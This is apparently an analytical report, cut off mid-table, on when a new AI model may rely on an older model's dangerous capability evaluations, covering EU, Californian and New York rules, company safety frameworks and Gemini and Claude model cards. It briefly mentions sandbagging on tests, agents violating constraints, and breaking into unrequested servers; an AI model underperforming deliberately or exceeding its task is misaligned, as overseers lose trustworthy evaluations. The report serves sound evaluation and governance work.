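# When two AI models count as equivalent for dangerous capability evaluations

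## What does it mean to say that two AI models are equivalent?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, sometimes with government institutes or outside firms, and use the results to decide whether to release it and how heavily to guard it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) in the European Union, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to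 carry out AI research.

A full evaluation is slow, mostly because it needs people. Red teams, groups of specialists who attack the model, try to get harmful help from it. Trials with novices test whether an untrained person gets further with the model than with a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort. In it, 77 people had the leading language models of mid-2025 and 76 others had only the internet. They all worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Four people with the models and five without completed the core steps. With so few successes, the result is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the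 two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The paper appeared about six months after the last session.

Long tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own, are hard to repeat for other reasons. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), evaluators who set agents long real-world tasks use small samples, step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and read its logs instead of relying on a single score. Even automated tests can be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs thousands of dollars. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators also often get limited access to a model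 and little time with it.

Models advance from week to week. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that evaluation could come to a halt if every release needed a new human trial. They suggest predicting trial results from cheap test scores and running real trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. Developers often take a simpler approach and apply the results from a model they have already tested, the reference model, to a new, cheaper or modified one, the candidate model.

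Several kinds of model are candidates for equivalence. One is a smaller sibling. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together and puts most of its effort into assessing Opus. Another candidate is an updated version of the same model. A third is a version of a large model that has been distilled (a smaller model is trained on its outputs) or compressed (its numbers are stored less precisely). A fourth is a rival's open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Casper and colleagues put such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at under a year even for open models that run on a personal computer.

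A family resemblance between the candidate and reference models is a reason to compare them, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues more generally that anyone who extends a finding from one system to another needs evidence about the differences that could make the finding invalid for the second system, and that asserting similarity isn't enough.

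### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Two models can be equivalent in one respect, such as capability, propensity or safeguards, and differ in another, so a claim of equivalence has to say which respect it means. Capability is what a competent person can get a model to do. Propensity is what the model tends to do. Safeguards are the measures its developer uses to block certain outputs, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. In cybersecurity, for example, the ability to find and exploit a flaw in a server is a capability, a tendency to break into servers that nobody asked the model to touch is a propensity, and a filter that blocks requests for attack code is a safeguard.

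A model's propensity to misbehave can rise or fall from one version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often than the older one in five families and more often in four. Showing that an update has the same skills as its predecessor therefore doesn't show that it will behave the same way, which matters most for loss of control.

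Safeguards can also hide differences in what two models know, because models that refuse every question about pathogens will both score near zero. Evaluators avoid this by testing "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse. Hong and colleagues similarly used models with the safety classifiers switched off. For an open-weight candidate, comparing models without safeguards is the only sensible comparison, since users can remove them.

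### Why not compare training compute?

One alternative to testing two models is to compare their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in each training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter for regulators because it is easy to calculate, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But they call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Post-training, which covers further training and other improvements after the main run, can also improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates they cite. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically used about 1% of the compute of the main run.

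Developers have since put far more into that later stage. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training. A comparison by training compute would have ranked GPT-5 as the less capable model. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the small model learns from a larger one whose training compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

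Training compute has limitations even as a filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the EU Code's safety chapter, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting warn that hundreds of models may cross that threshold within a few years, so it may no longer pick out the most advanced ones.

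### From answers to a capability

That leaves testing. A benchmark is a standardised set of questions or tasks, called items, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. This score is different from the capability it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a model that passed 430 of 500 questions. Adding similar questions gives a more precise estimate of how the model does on questions of that sort, but no reason to think it would do as well on other formats or in actual use. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, add that two models with the same share of right answers can receive different estimates of ability if the statistical method gives some items more weight than others.

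Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. Each score is a lower bound on capability, since a more skilled or patient evaluator might get more from the model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this formally, taking the estimated danger to be the highest level at which any test succeeds. When tests are insensitive, the estimate is too low, and evaluators notice late that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Comparing two models' scores therefore means comparing two lower bounds, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) notes that scoring systems at one fixed computing budget can even change their order.

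A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has decided to require action, such as stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework as setting its "High" threshold at capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. An equivalence margin, by contrast, is the largest difference between two models that the parties agree in advance to ignore. Some margin is necessary because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal.

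### Three claims under one word

Let R be the reference model's capability in some domain, C the candidate's, and m the margin. People who call the models "equivalent" may mean any of these:

- no more capable: C ≤ R + m
- at least as capable: C ≥ R − m
- two-sided equivalence: both at once, so that C lies within m of R in either direction

Developers skip tests by claiming that a candidate model is no more capable than a reference model, and the EU Code allows this under its own conditions. Once a regulator or a company's safety board accepts the claim, the developer applies the reference model's clean result to the candidate and releases the candidate without a full evaluation. If the claim is false, the public gets a model more dangerous than any that evaluators have cleared, and nobody can recall it if its weights are public. Wrongly rejecting the claim leads to an unnecessary evaluation,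 which causes months of delay and takes expert time that could have gone to a model that really was new. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that in human trials of this kind a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and the same is surely true when deciding whether to skip the trial.

Regulators and cautious developers use the at-least-as-capable claim to require the reference model's safeguards for the candidate without proving the danger again. The AI Act uses a version of this claim in its definition of "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if its abilities "match or exceed" what the leading models are known to be able to do. Wrongly accepting the claim puts heavy obligations on a weaker model, so its developer pays for unnecessary protection and legitimate users, such as biologists, run into refusals. Wrongly rejecting it is the dangerous mistake, because a model as capable as the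 reference is then released with lighter protection.

The burden of proof for an equivalence claim must therefore depend on what the claim is used for. Requiring strong evidence protects the public when a developer wants to skip a test, but it puts the public at risk when a regulator wants safeguards, because weak evidence that a candidate matches the reference is not evidence that the candidate is safe.

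Two-sided equivalence matters to people who want to apply a study's numerical estimate to another model, not just its verdict. Anyone who cites the trial by Hong and colleagues as an estimate of what novices can do with the models of late 2026 is treating those models as equivalent, in both directions, to the ones of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues don't do this; they tie their finding to the models they used. Wrongly accepting equivalence can make people too complacent or too alarmed, and wrongly rejecting it means repeating a study unnecessarily. Two-sided equivalence is usually a stricter standard than a release decision needs, because a candidate far weaker than a harmless reference model would fail it without giving any cause for concern.

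An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Heron, the reference model, and Wren, the candidate, have taken the same tests, which are scored from 0 to 100, with a margin of 3 points. Suppose for simplicity that the scores measure capability without error.

| Domain | Heron | Wren | Difference | No more capable? | At least as capable? | Two-sided equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
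| Biology | 62 | 54 | −8 | yes | no | no |
| Cyber | 48 | 49 | +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| AI research | 40 | 47 | +7 | no | yes | no |

Both models average exactly 50 across the three domains, and all three claims are true of those averages. Within individual domains, all three claims are true only in cyber.

If the capability threshold is 50 in every domain, both Heron and Wren are over it in biology, although Wren is clearly no more capable than Heron. The no-more-capable claim is true there but gives no reason to relax any requirements, because it can show that Wren is below the threshold only if Heron is. The at-least-as-capable claim is false in biology, and a regulator who relied on it alone to decide whether to require safeguards would leave Wren without safeguards it needs. In AI research, Wren exceeds Heron by more than the margin, so it needs its own evaluation, which would show that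 it is below the threshold.

Heron's clean result in cyber can't safely be passed on to a candidate model. Heron scores 48, two points below the threshold, but the margin is three points, so a candidate that scores 51 would count as no more capable than Heron despite being over the threshold. A clean result can be passed on safely only if the reference model's score R plus the margin m is below the threshold (R + m < 50 here). Heron would have to score below 47, or the parties would have to agree on a margin of less than two points.

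## What do laws and company safety policies require?

The most detailed rules for relying on another model's results are in the EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it another way.

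The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers equivalence in Appendix 2 of its safety chapter. It calls the model whose results count a "safe reference model" and the candidate that relies on those results a "similarly safe or safer model". Both labels apply to one risk at a time, so a model can be a safe reference for cyberattacks without being one for biological weapons.

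### What the EU Code requires of the reference model

A model can qualify as a reference in two ways. Its developer may have taken it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report on the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Or the model may have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In either case, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. For the older models, this is the only check on danger that Appendix 2 requires.

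A model over the capability threshold can still have "acceptable" risks if its developer adds safeguards. Heron, the invented reference model in the last section, was over the threshold in biology, but it could be a safe reference there if its safeguards were good enough. Wren would then need safeguards just as strong, because Heron's risks would be acceptable only because of its safeguards.

The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (its tools, computing power and access). The Code assumes this visibility for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A rival's closed model will almost never meet that standard. An open-weight model comes closer, but the parameters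 alone don't provide everything needed for a full assessment. In practice, the rule mostly lets companies compare their new models with their own older ones.

### What the EU Code requires of the candidate

The developer must first identify the candidate's risks and find no materially different way it could cause harm. A smaller model can fail this test even if it scores lower than the reference model. For example, if the smaller model runs on a laptop and the reference model runs only on the company's servers, people can misuse the smaller model where nobody is monitoring them.

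Next come the benchmarks. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", the candidate's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". For each benchmark i, the condition is

C_i ≤ R_i + ε

where C_i and R_i are the two models' scores and ε is the negligible margin. The Code gives no value for ε. It isn't even clear what kind of quantity it is. "Margin of error" suggests the noise in a measurement, which shrinks as the developer runs more questions. An equivalence margin allows for real differences, and no amount of testing makes it smaller. A separate sentence in the Code does make such an allowance: the developer may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

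The developer must also know of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount. This covers differences in propensities and safeguards as well as capabilities, including ones that a benchmark would miss. But the requirement is weakened by covering only known differences, since a developer who has done little testing knows of few.

Samwald and colleagues then add a requirement that limits the allowances. The developer must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when judging the scores, the known differences and its own visibility into the reference. Suppose a benchmark score can be off by two points either way. Under a generous reading of "negligible margin of error", the developer could accept a candidate that scores two points above the reference. Under a reading that starts from the safety margin, the candidate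 would have to score at least two points below it. The stricter reading fits the text better, because the safety margin is an obligation and the allowance for minor increases is only a permission.

The Code's general rules on evaluation still apply to "light-weight" benchmarks, including those on state-of-the-art elicitation and precautions against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly require the developer to give both models the same tools and computing budget, but a comparison would mean little without that.

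Together, the conditions amount to a claim that, for each risk, the candidate is no more capable than the model it is compared with, and that nothing else known about the candidate makes it more dangerous.

### What a developer gains from the status

The Code attaches four exemptions to the status of similarly safe or safer model:

- The developer doesn't need independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
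- After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It can skip the update of the Model Report that its most capable models otherwise need every six months, if the status holds for every risk it has identified.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models have the status, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

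The requirement for the developer's own evaluations has no matching exception. But the text refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full assessment, so the drafters evidently expected developers to do less internal work too, though they didn't list which parts could be cut. The developer must still produce a Model Report and justify in it how both models meet the conditions of Appendix 2.

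The Code also counts safe reference models and the candidates that rely on them as "similar models", and it lists a serious incident or near miss with a similar model as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. A developer who argues that Wren is like Heron may therefore have to update Wren's report after a serious incident or near miss with Heron.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped for the candidate. This rule prevents a sudden gap in compliance when an old assessment turns out to be wrong, but it also allows a model to stay on sale for up to six months after the main evidence for its safety is no longer valid. Other parts of the Code still apply during that time, including the duty to act if the developer finds the candidate's own risks unacceptable.

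Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues use a simpler comparison. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. Presumably this is because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. This is a no-more-capable claim with no allowance, because the model must be worse, not just equal. The Code doesn't specify how to test this, or what happens when a model is less capable overall but more capable in biology.

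### The AI Act and the US state laws

The AI Act's "match or exceed" definition of high-impact capabilities works in the opposite direction, since it brings a model under the rules. It sets no margin and doesn't require visibility into the most advanced models, which serve as the reference, even though these are mostly closed and belong to other companies. The presumption based on training compute partly makes up for that lack of visibility, but it has the weaknesses described in the last section.

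The definition's threshold also rises as the best models improve. A model that matches the best of 2025 will not match the best of 2027, so under the definition alone it would cease to have high-impact capabilities, even though it would be no less able to help with a weapon. Appendix 2 of the Code is the steadier standard because it compares a candidate with a particular model that somebody has assessed.

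California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which dates from September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer makes to an earlier model. A distilled model can fall below this threshold however capable it is. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. These rules contain none of the three equivalence claims.

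New York's legislature addressed that case directly in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, whether or not they were as capable as the original. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it towards California's approach, so the final law may treat distilled models differently.

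### What the companies' own policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a model released between reports only if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If a model used internally significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

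A model that doesn't meet the trigger can wait for the next Risk Report, so the claim that it is no more capable only delays its coverage by a few months. In the report, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Of these rules, this comes closest to two-sided equivalence, because one analysis has to be true of every model in the group. The policy doesn't define "similar" or "significantly", or specify tests for either.

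Anthropic makes these decisions itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report, and the officer also decides what the policy means. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information that matters to the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.

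Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, mainly distinguishes between new models and new versions of existing ones. A new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, except for some small, low-risk releases. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A later version needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

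Google runs a "material capability change assessment" when a round of post-training ends. It considers where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous capability evaluations to confirm that the version is still below the thresholds. Google always compares the version with the last one that had a full assessment. It may use the same procedure for models that aren't at the frontier. A distilled model could fall into that group or count as a version of its parent, depending on how one reads "primarily".

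The second condition makes Google's rule looser than a requirement that a new version be no more capable than its reference. Google can skip the full assessment for a materially better version if it judges that the version is far enough from danger. That is defensible when there is enough room below the threshold. Google tries to ensure this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch models that might reach those levels before the next assessment. These alert thresholds serve the same purpose as requiring R + m to stay below the threshold, although Google publishes no figure for m.

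OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, is the company's own policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI compares a model with fixed risk tiers. Before release, models within its scope go through automated tests, for which OpenAI has set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. Low scores can help rule out that a model has reached the tier, but high scores don't prove that it has, and OpenAI also considers evidence from red teams, outside experts and more expensive tests. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

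Comparing a model with a tier requires no reference model, since the only condition is that C plus a safety margin stays below the threshold. But it saves less work, because each model needs enough testing of its own to be placed in a tier. OpenAI decides how much testing is enough by "holistic judgment", with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't detail the capability evaluations either.

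*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two levels. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold.

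| Rule | Claim it needs | Evidence | Margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, similarly safe model | No more capable, for each risk | Risk scenarios, light benchmarks, known differences | "Negligible", with a safety margin against it | Developer, with a justification to the AI Office |
| EU Code, theft protection | Less capable than an open-weight model | Not specified | None | Developer |
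| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | At least as capable as the most advanced models | Recorded capabilities; training compute as a presumption | None | Developer notifies the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | None | Training compute; extent of modification | "Substantially" modified | Developer, by criteria it publishes |
| Anthropic | No more capable than models already analysed | Not specified | "Significantly" | Anthropic |
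| Google DeepMind | No more capable than the last assessed version, or still safely below the thresholds | Origin, size, general benchmarks, sometimes light danger tests | "Material" | Google |
| OpenAI | None; comparison with fixed tiers | Automated tests, red teams, experts | "Appropriate" safety margins | OpenAI |

### Rivals' models as the reference

All three companies also have clauses that compare their models with other companies' models. These clauses are based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. Google DeepMind argues that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab*, 2025).

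This is again a claim that the candidate is no more capable than a reference model, but here the reference is merely available and may well be dangerous. It therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the candidate adds little risk, and does not settle whether the existing risk is already high. The evidence is also weaker, because a company can usually test a rival's closed model only from outside, with its safeguards switched on. The EU Code's visibility condition would rule out most such comparisons. If two companies each cite the other's model, both can lower their safeguards without showing that either model is safe.

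Anthropic sets the most procedural requirements for using the marginal risk argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how that affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

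Some comparisons in the policy also make the rules stricter. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply.

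A fixed baseline avoids part of the problem, because a rival's later release can't raise it and make a new model look harmless. OpenAI defines its middle tier for chemical and biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Should "significant" and "negligible" have numbers?

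Anthropic's experience is a strong argument for leaving numbers out of these policies. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in compute, between a tested model and the next capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of evaluations hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that the available methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

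Under the replacement, which still set a numerical threshold, Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the training uses it. The current policy uses a ninefold increase to illustrate a year of progress, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. An outsider with the right data could have checked such a rule in a way that nobody can check whether a model is "significantly more capable".

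There are other reasons to be cautious about numbers. A two-point difference may be trivial on one benchmark but may separate a model that can complete an attack from one that can't on another, so a single figure in a law would be wrong for most tests. Benchmarks also go out of date faster than laws do. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

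However, undefined words let the company that gains from a lenient answer make the decision. A company that has promised to act only on "significant" differences, with no margin agreed in advance, can look at the scores before deciding what counts as significant. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI, says that Google's framework relies on internal judgement and doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree. Vague terms do more harm when nobody outside the company can question how it applied them.

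The case against is stronger, at least for the EU Code. Anthropic's failed buffer is evidence against keeping one number in a policy for years, but not against choosing a number for each comparison before testing begins, with a reason that fits the benchmark and the risk. Developers who use Appendix 2 already have to justify doing so in the Model Report, so recording the margin and the date they chose it would add very little work. The AI Office could then see whether the margin one company called "negligible" was three times another's. At present the public often can't see even the justification, because developers don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

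## How have developers argued that a new model needs no full evaluation?

When Google or Anthropic releases a model, it also publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model and summarises its tests. Since late 2025, several of these cards have included a short argument that results from a model the company has already assessed also apply to the new one. The companies make these arguments under their own safety policies, not the EU Code, but the reasoning is much the same.

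### Google's Flash models

Google's Gemini family includes a larger line of models, Pro, and a faster, cheaper line, Flash. In November 2025, Google published its full assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A month later it released Gemini 3 Flash, which it had built on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Flash was unlikely to reach any of Google's critical capability levels because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't reached any. Google published no dangerous capability scores for Flash. The safety scores in the card cover ordinary content rules and tone, and they compare Flash with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

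Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro at some skills but not others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic questions, Flash scores 33.7% and Pro 37.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Flash scores higher, at 49.6% to 43.3%. The Flash scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the Pro scores from its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Both model cards give the same scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on these tests, so Google probably ran them the same way both times.

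Google fully assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model stayed below the alert thresholds in every domain except cyber, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the threshold. Google then used it as the reference for three cheaper models.

Google could no longer call the first of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, less capable, because it has the higher score in ten of the 13 comparisons on the card. In May, Google therefore made the narrower claim that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas that matter for severe risk. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyber, Google also ran extra cyber tests. It reported that 3.5 Flash was below the critical level but did not give scores.

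Google repeated the claim in July in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), although 3.6 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on all ten scores that the model card lists for both. It scores 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, it scores 63.9%, compared with 42.6%. Google's safety framework covers machine learning research, but Google doesn't explain why a 21-point gain on MLE-Bench isn't material. It may have had a good reason, since it found that the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, could complete individual coding tasks but still couldn't chain them into a whole research project without human help.

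Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), also from July, makes the same comparison with 3.1 Pro for an even cheaper model but omits 3.1 Pro from the benchmark table. The 3.6 Flash card has scores for both models, and they mostly support Google's case. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Flash-Lite scores 54.0% and 3.1 Pro 73.8%. They tie at 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Flash-Lite is ahead on a test of office work.

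Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) summarises a new full assessment that Google did in August. The model reached the alert thresholds for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but no critical level. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate and actionable information from it at every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed it below the critical level because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

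Three weeks later, on 2 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) claims that the new model has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the framework's domains compared with 3.7 Flash, and so is unlikely to reach any of the critical levels. Google cites its own assessments but doesn't describe them or give scores. It also doesn't mention that 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds, and it reports no extra cyber tests like those for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash.

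Google described Gemini 3.8 Flash differently to customers. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* advertises "significant" gains in coding and reasoning and attributes them partly to training in cybersecurity. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* shows the model ahead of 3.7 Flash on six of seven benchmarks, with the largest gain on Terminal-bench 2.1, from 81.6% to 90.8%. But the model card for 3.7 Flash reports 85.8% on that benchmark, which would reduce the gain from about nine points to five.

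These descriptions are compatible, since a model can get better at writing software without getting much better at attacking it. But training a model in cybersecurity is an obvious reason to expect its cyber capabilities to change, and without scores nobody outside Google can tell whether the change was immaterial.

| Candidate | Reference | General benchmarks, candidate against reference | Published evidence on dangerous capabilities |
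|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Mixed, judging by later cards | None for the candidate |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Higher on 10 of 13 | Verdict of extra cyber tests, no scores |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Higher on 10 of 10 | Verdict of extra cyber tests, no scores |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reference left out of the card | None for the candidate |
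| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Higher on 6 of 7, in the developer's guide | None for the candidate |

The missing scores matter most for 3.8 Flash, because its reference model, 3.7 Flash, had already reached the alert thresholds in the CBRN and cyber domains. In the card for 3.1 Pro, Google describes these thresholds as a "safety buffer" for models it develops before the next regular round of tests. That buffer supported the case for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash in CBRN, but it can't support the case for 3.8 Flash in either domain. Under its framework, Google DeepMind responds to a model that reaches an alert threshold by analysing how close it is to the critical level and planning safeguards. To extend the result for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, Google would need to know how far 3.7 Flash was from the critical level and how much capability 3.8 Flash had gained, and it has published neither. Google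 released both models with safeguards against misuse in the two domains, which limits the harm if its judgement was wrong.

The August result also raises the question of whether Google's earlier comparisons were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February, and 3.7 Flash was over it six months later. In between, Google had released 3.5 and 3.6 Flash on the grounds that neither was materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in this domain. Some of the increase may already have been present in those two models, or nearly all of it may have come between 3.6 and 3.7. Google revised its framework in April, so it may also have changed its tests or thresholds. In any case, its conclusion that 3.6 Flash was below the critical level probably holds, because the stronger 3.7 Flash was below it too.

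### Claude Haiku 4.5 and three ways to read its scores

Anthropic has published much more detail than Google, so outsiders can rework its argument. The best example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that was stricter for more capable models. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in May 2025 and its two most recent models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, at the stricter ASL-3. It had to decide whether Haiku 4.5 needed ASL-3 too. In biology, that depended on whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

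For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic relied on automated tests alone, with no novice trials or expert red teaming. It didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release because it didn't consider it a frontier model. It did take some care over elicitation, testing several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, and reporting results from the version that scored highest on most tests.

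The scores on the five biology evaluations are below. LAB-Bench covers laboratory research skills, and the virology questions include images. The long-form tasks cover the steps of acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. The screening test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
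| LAB-Bench: protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LAB-Bench: DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 |
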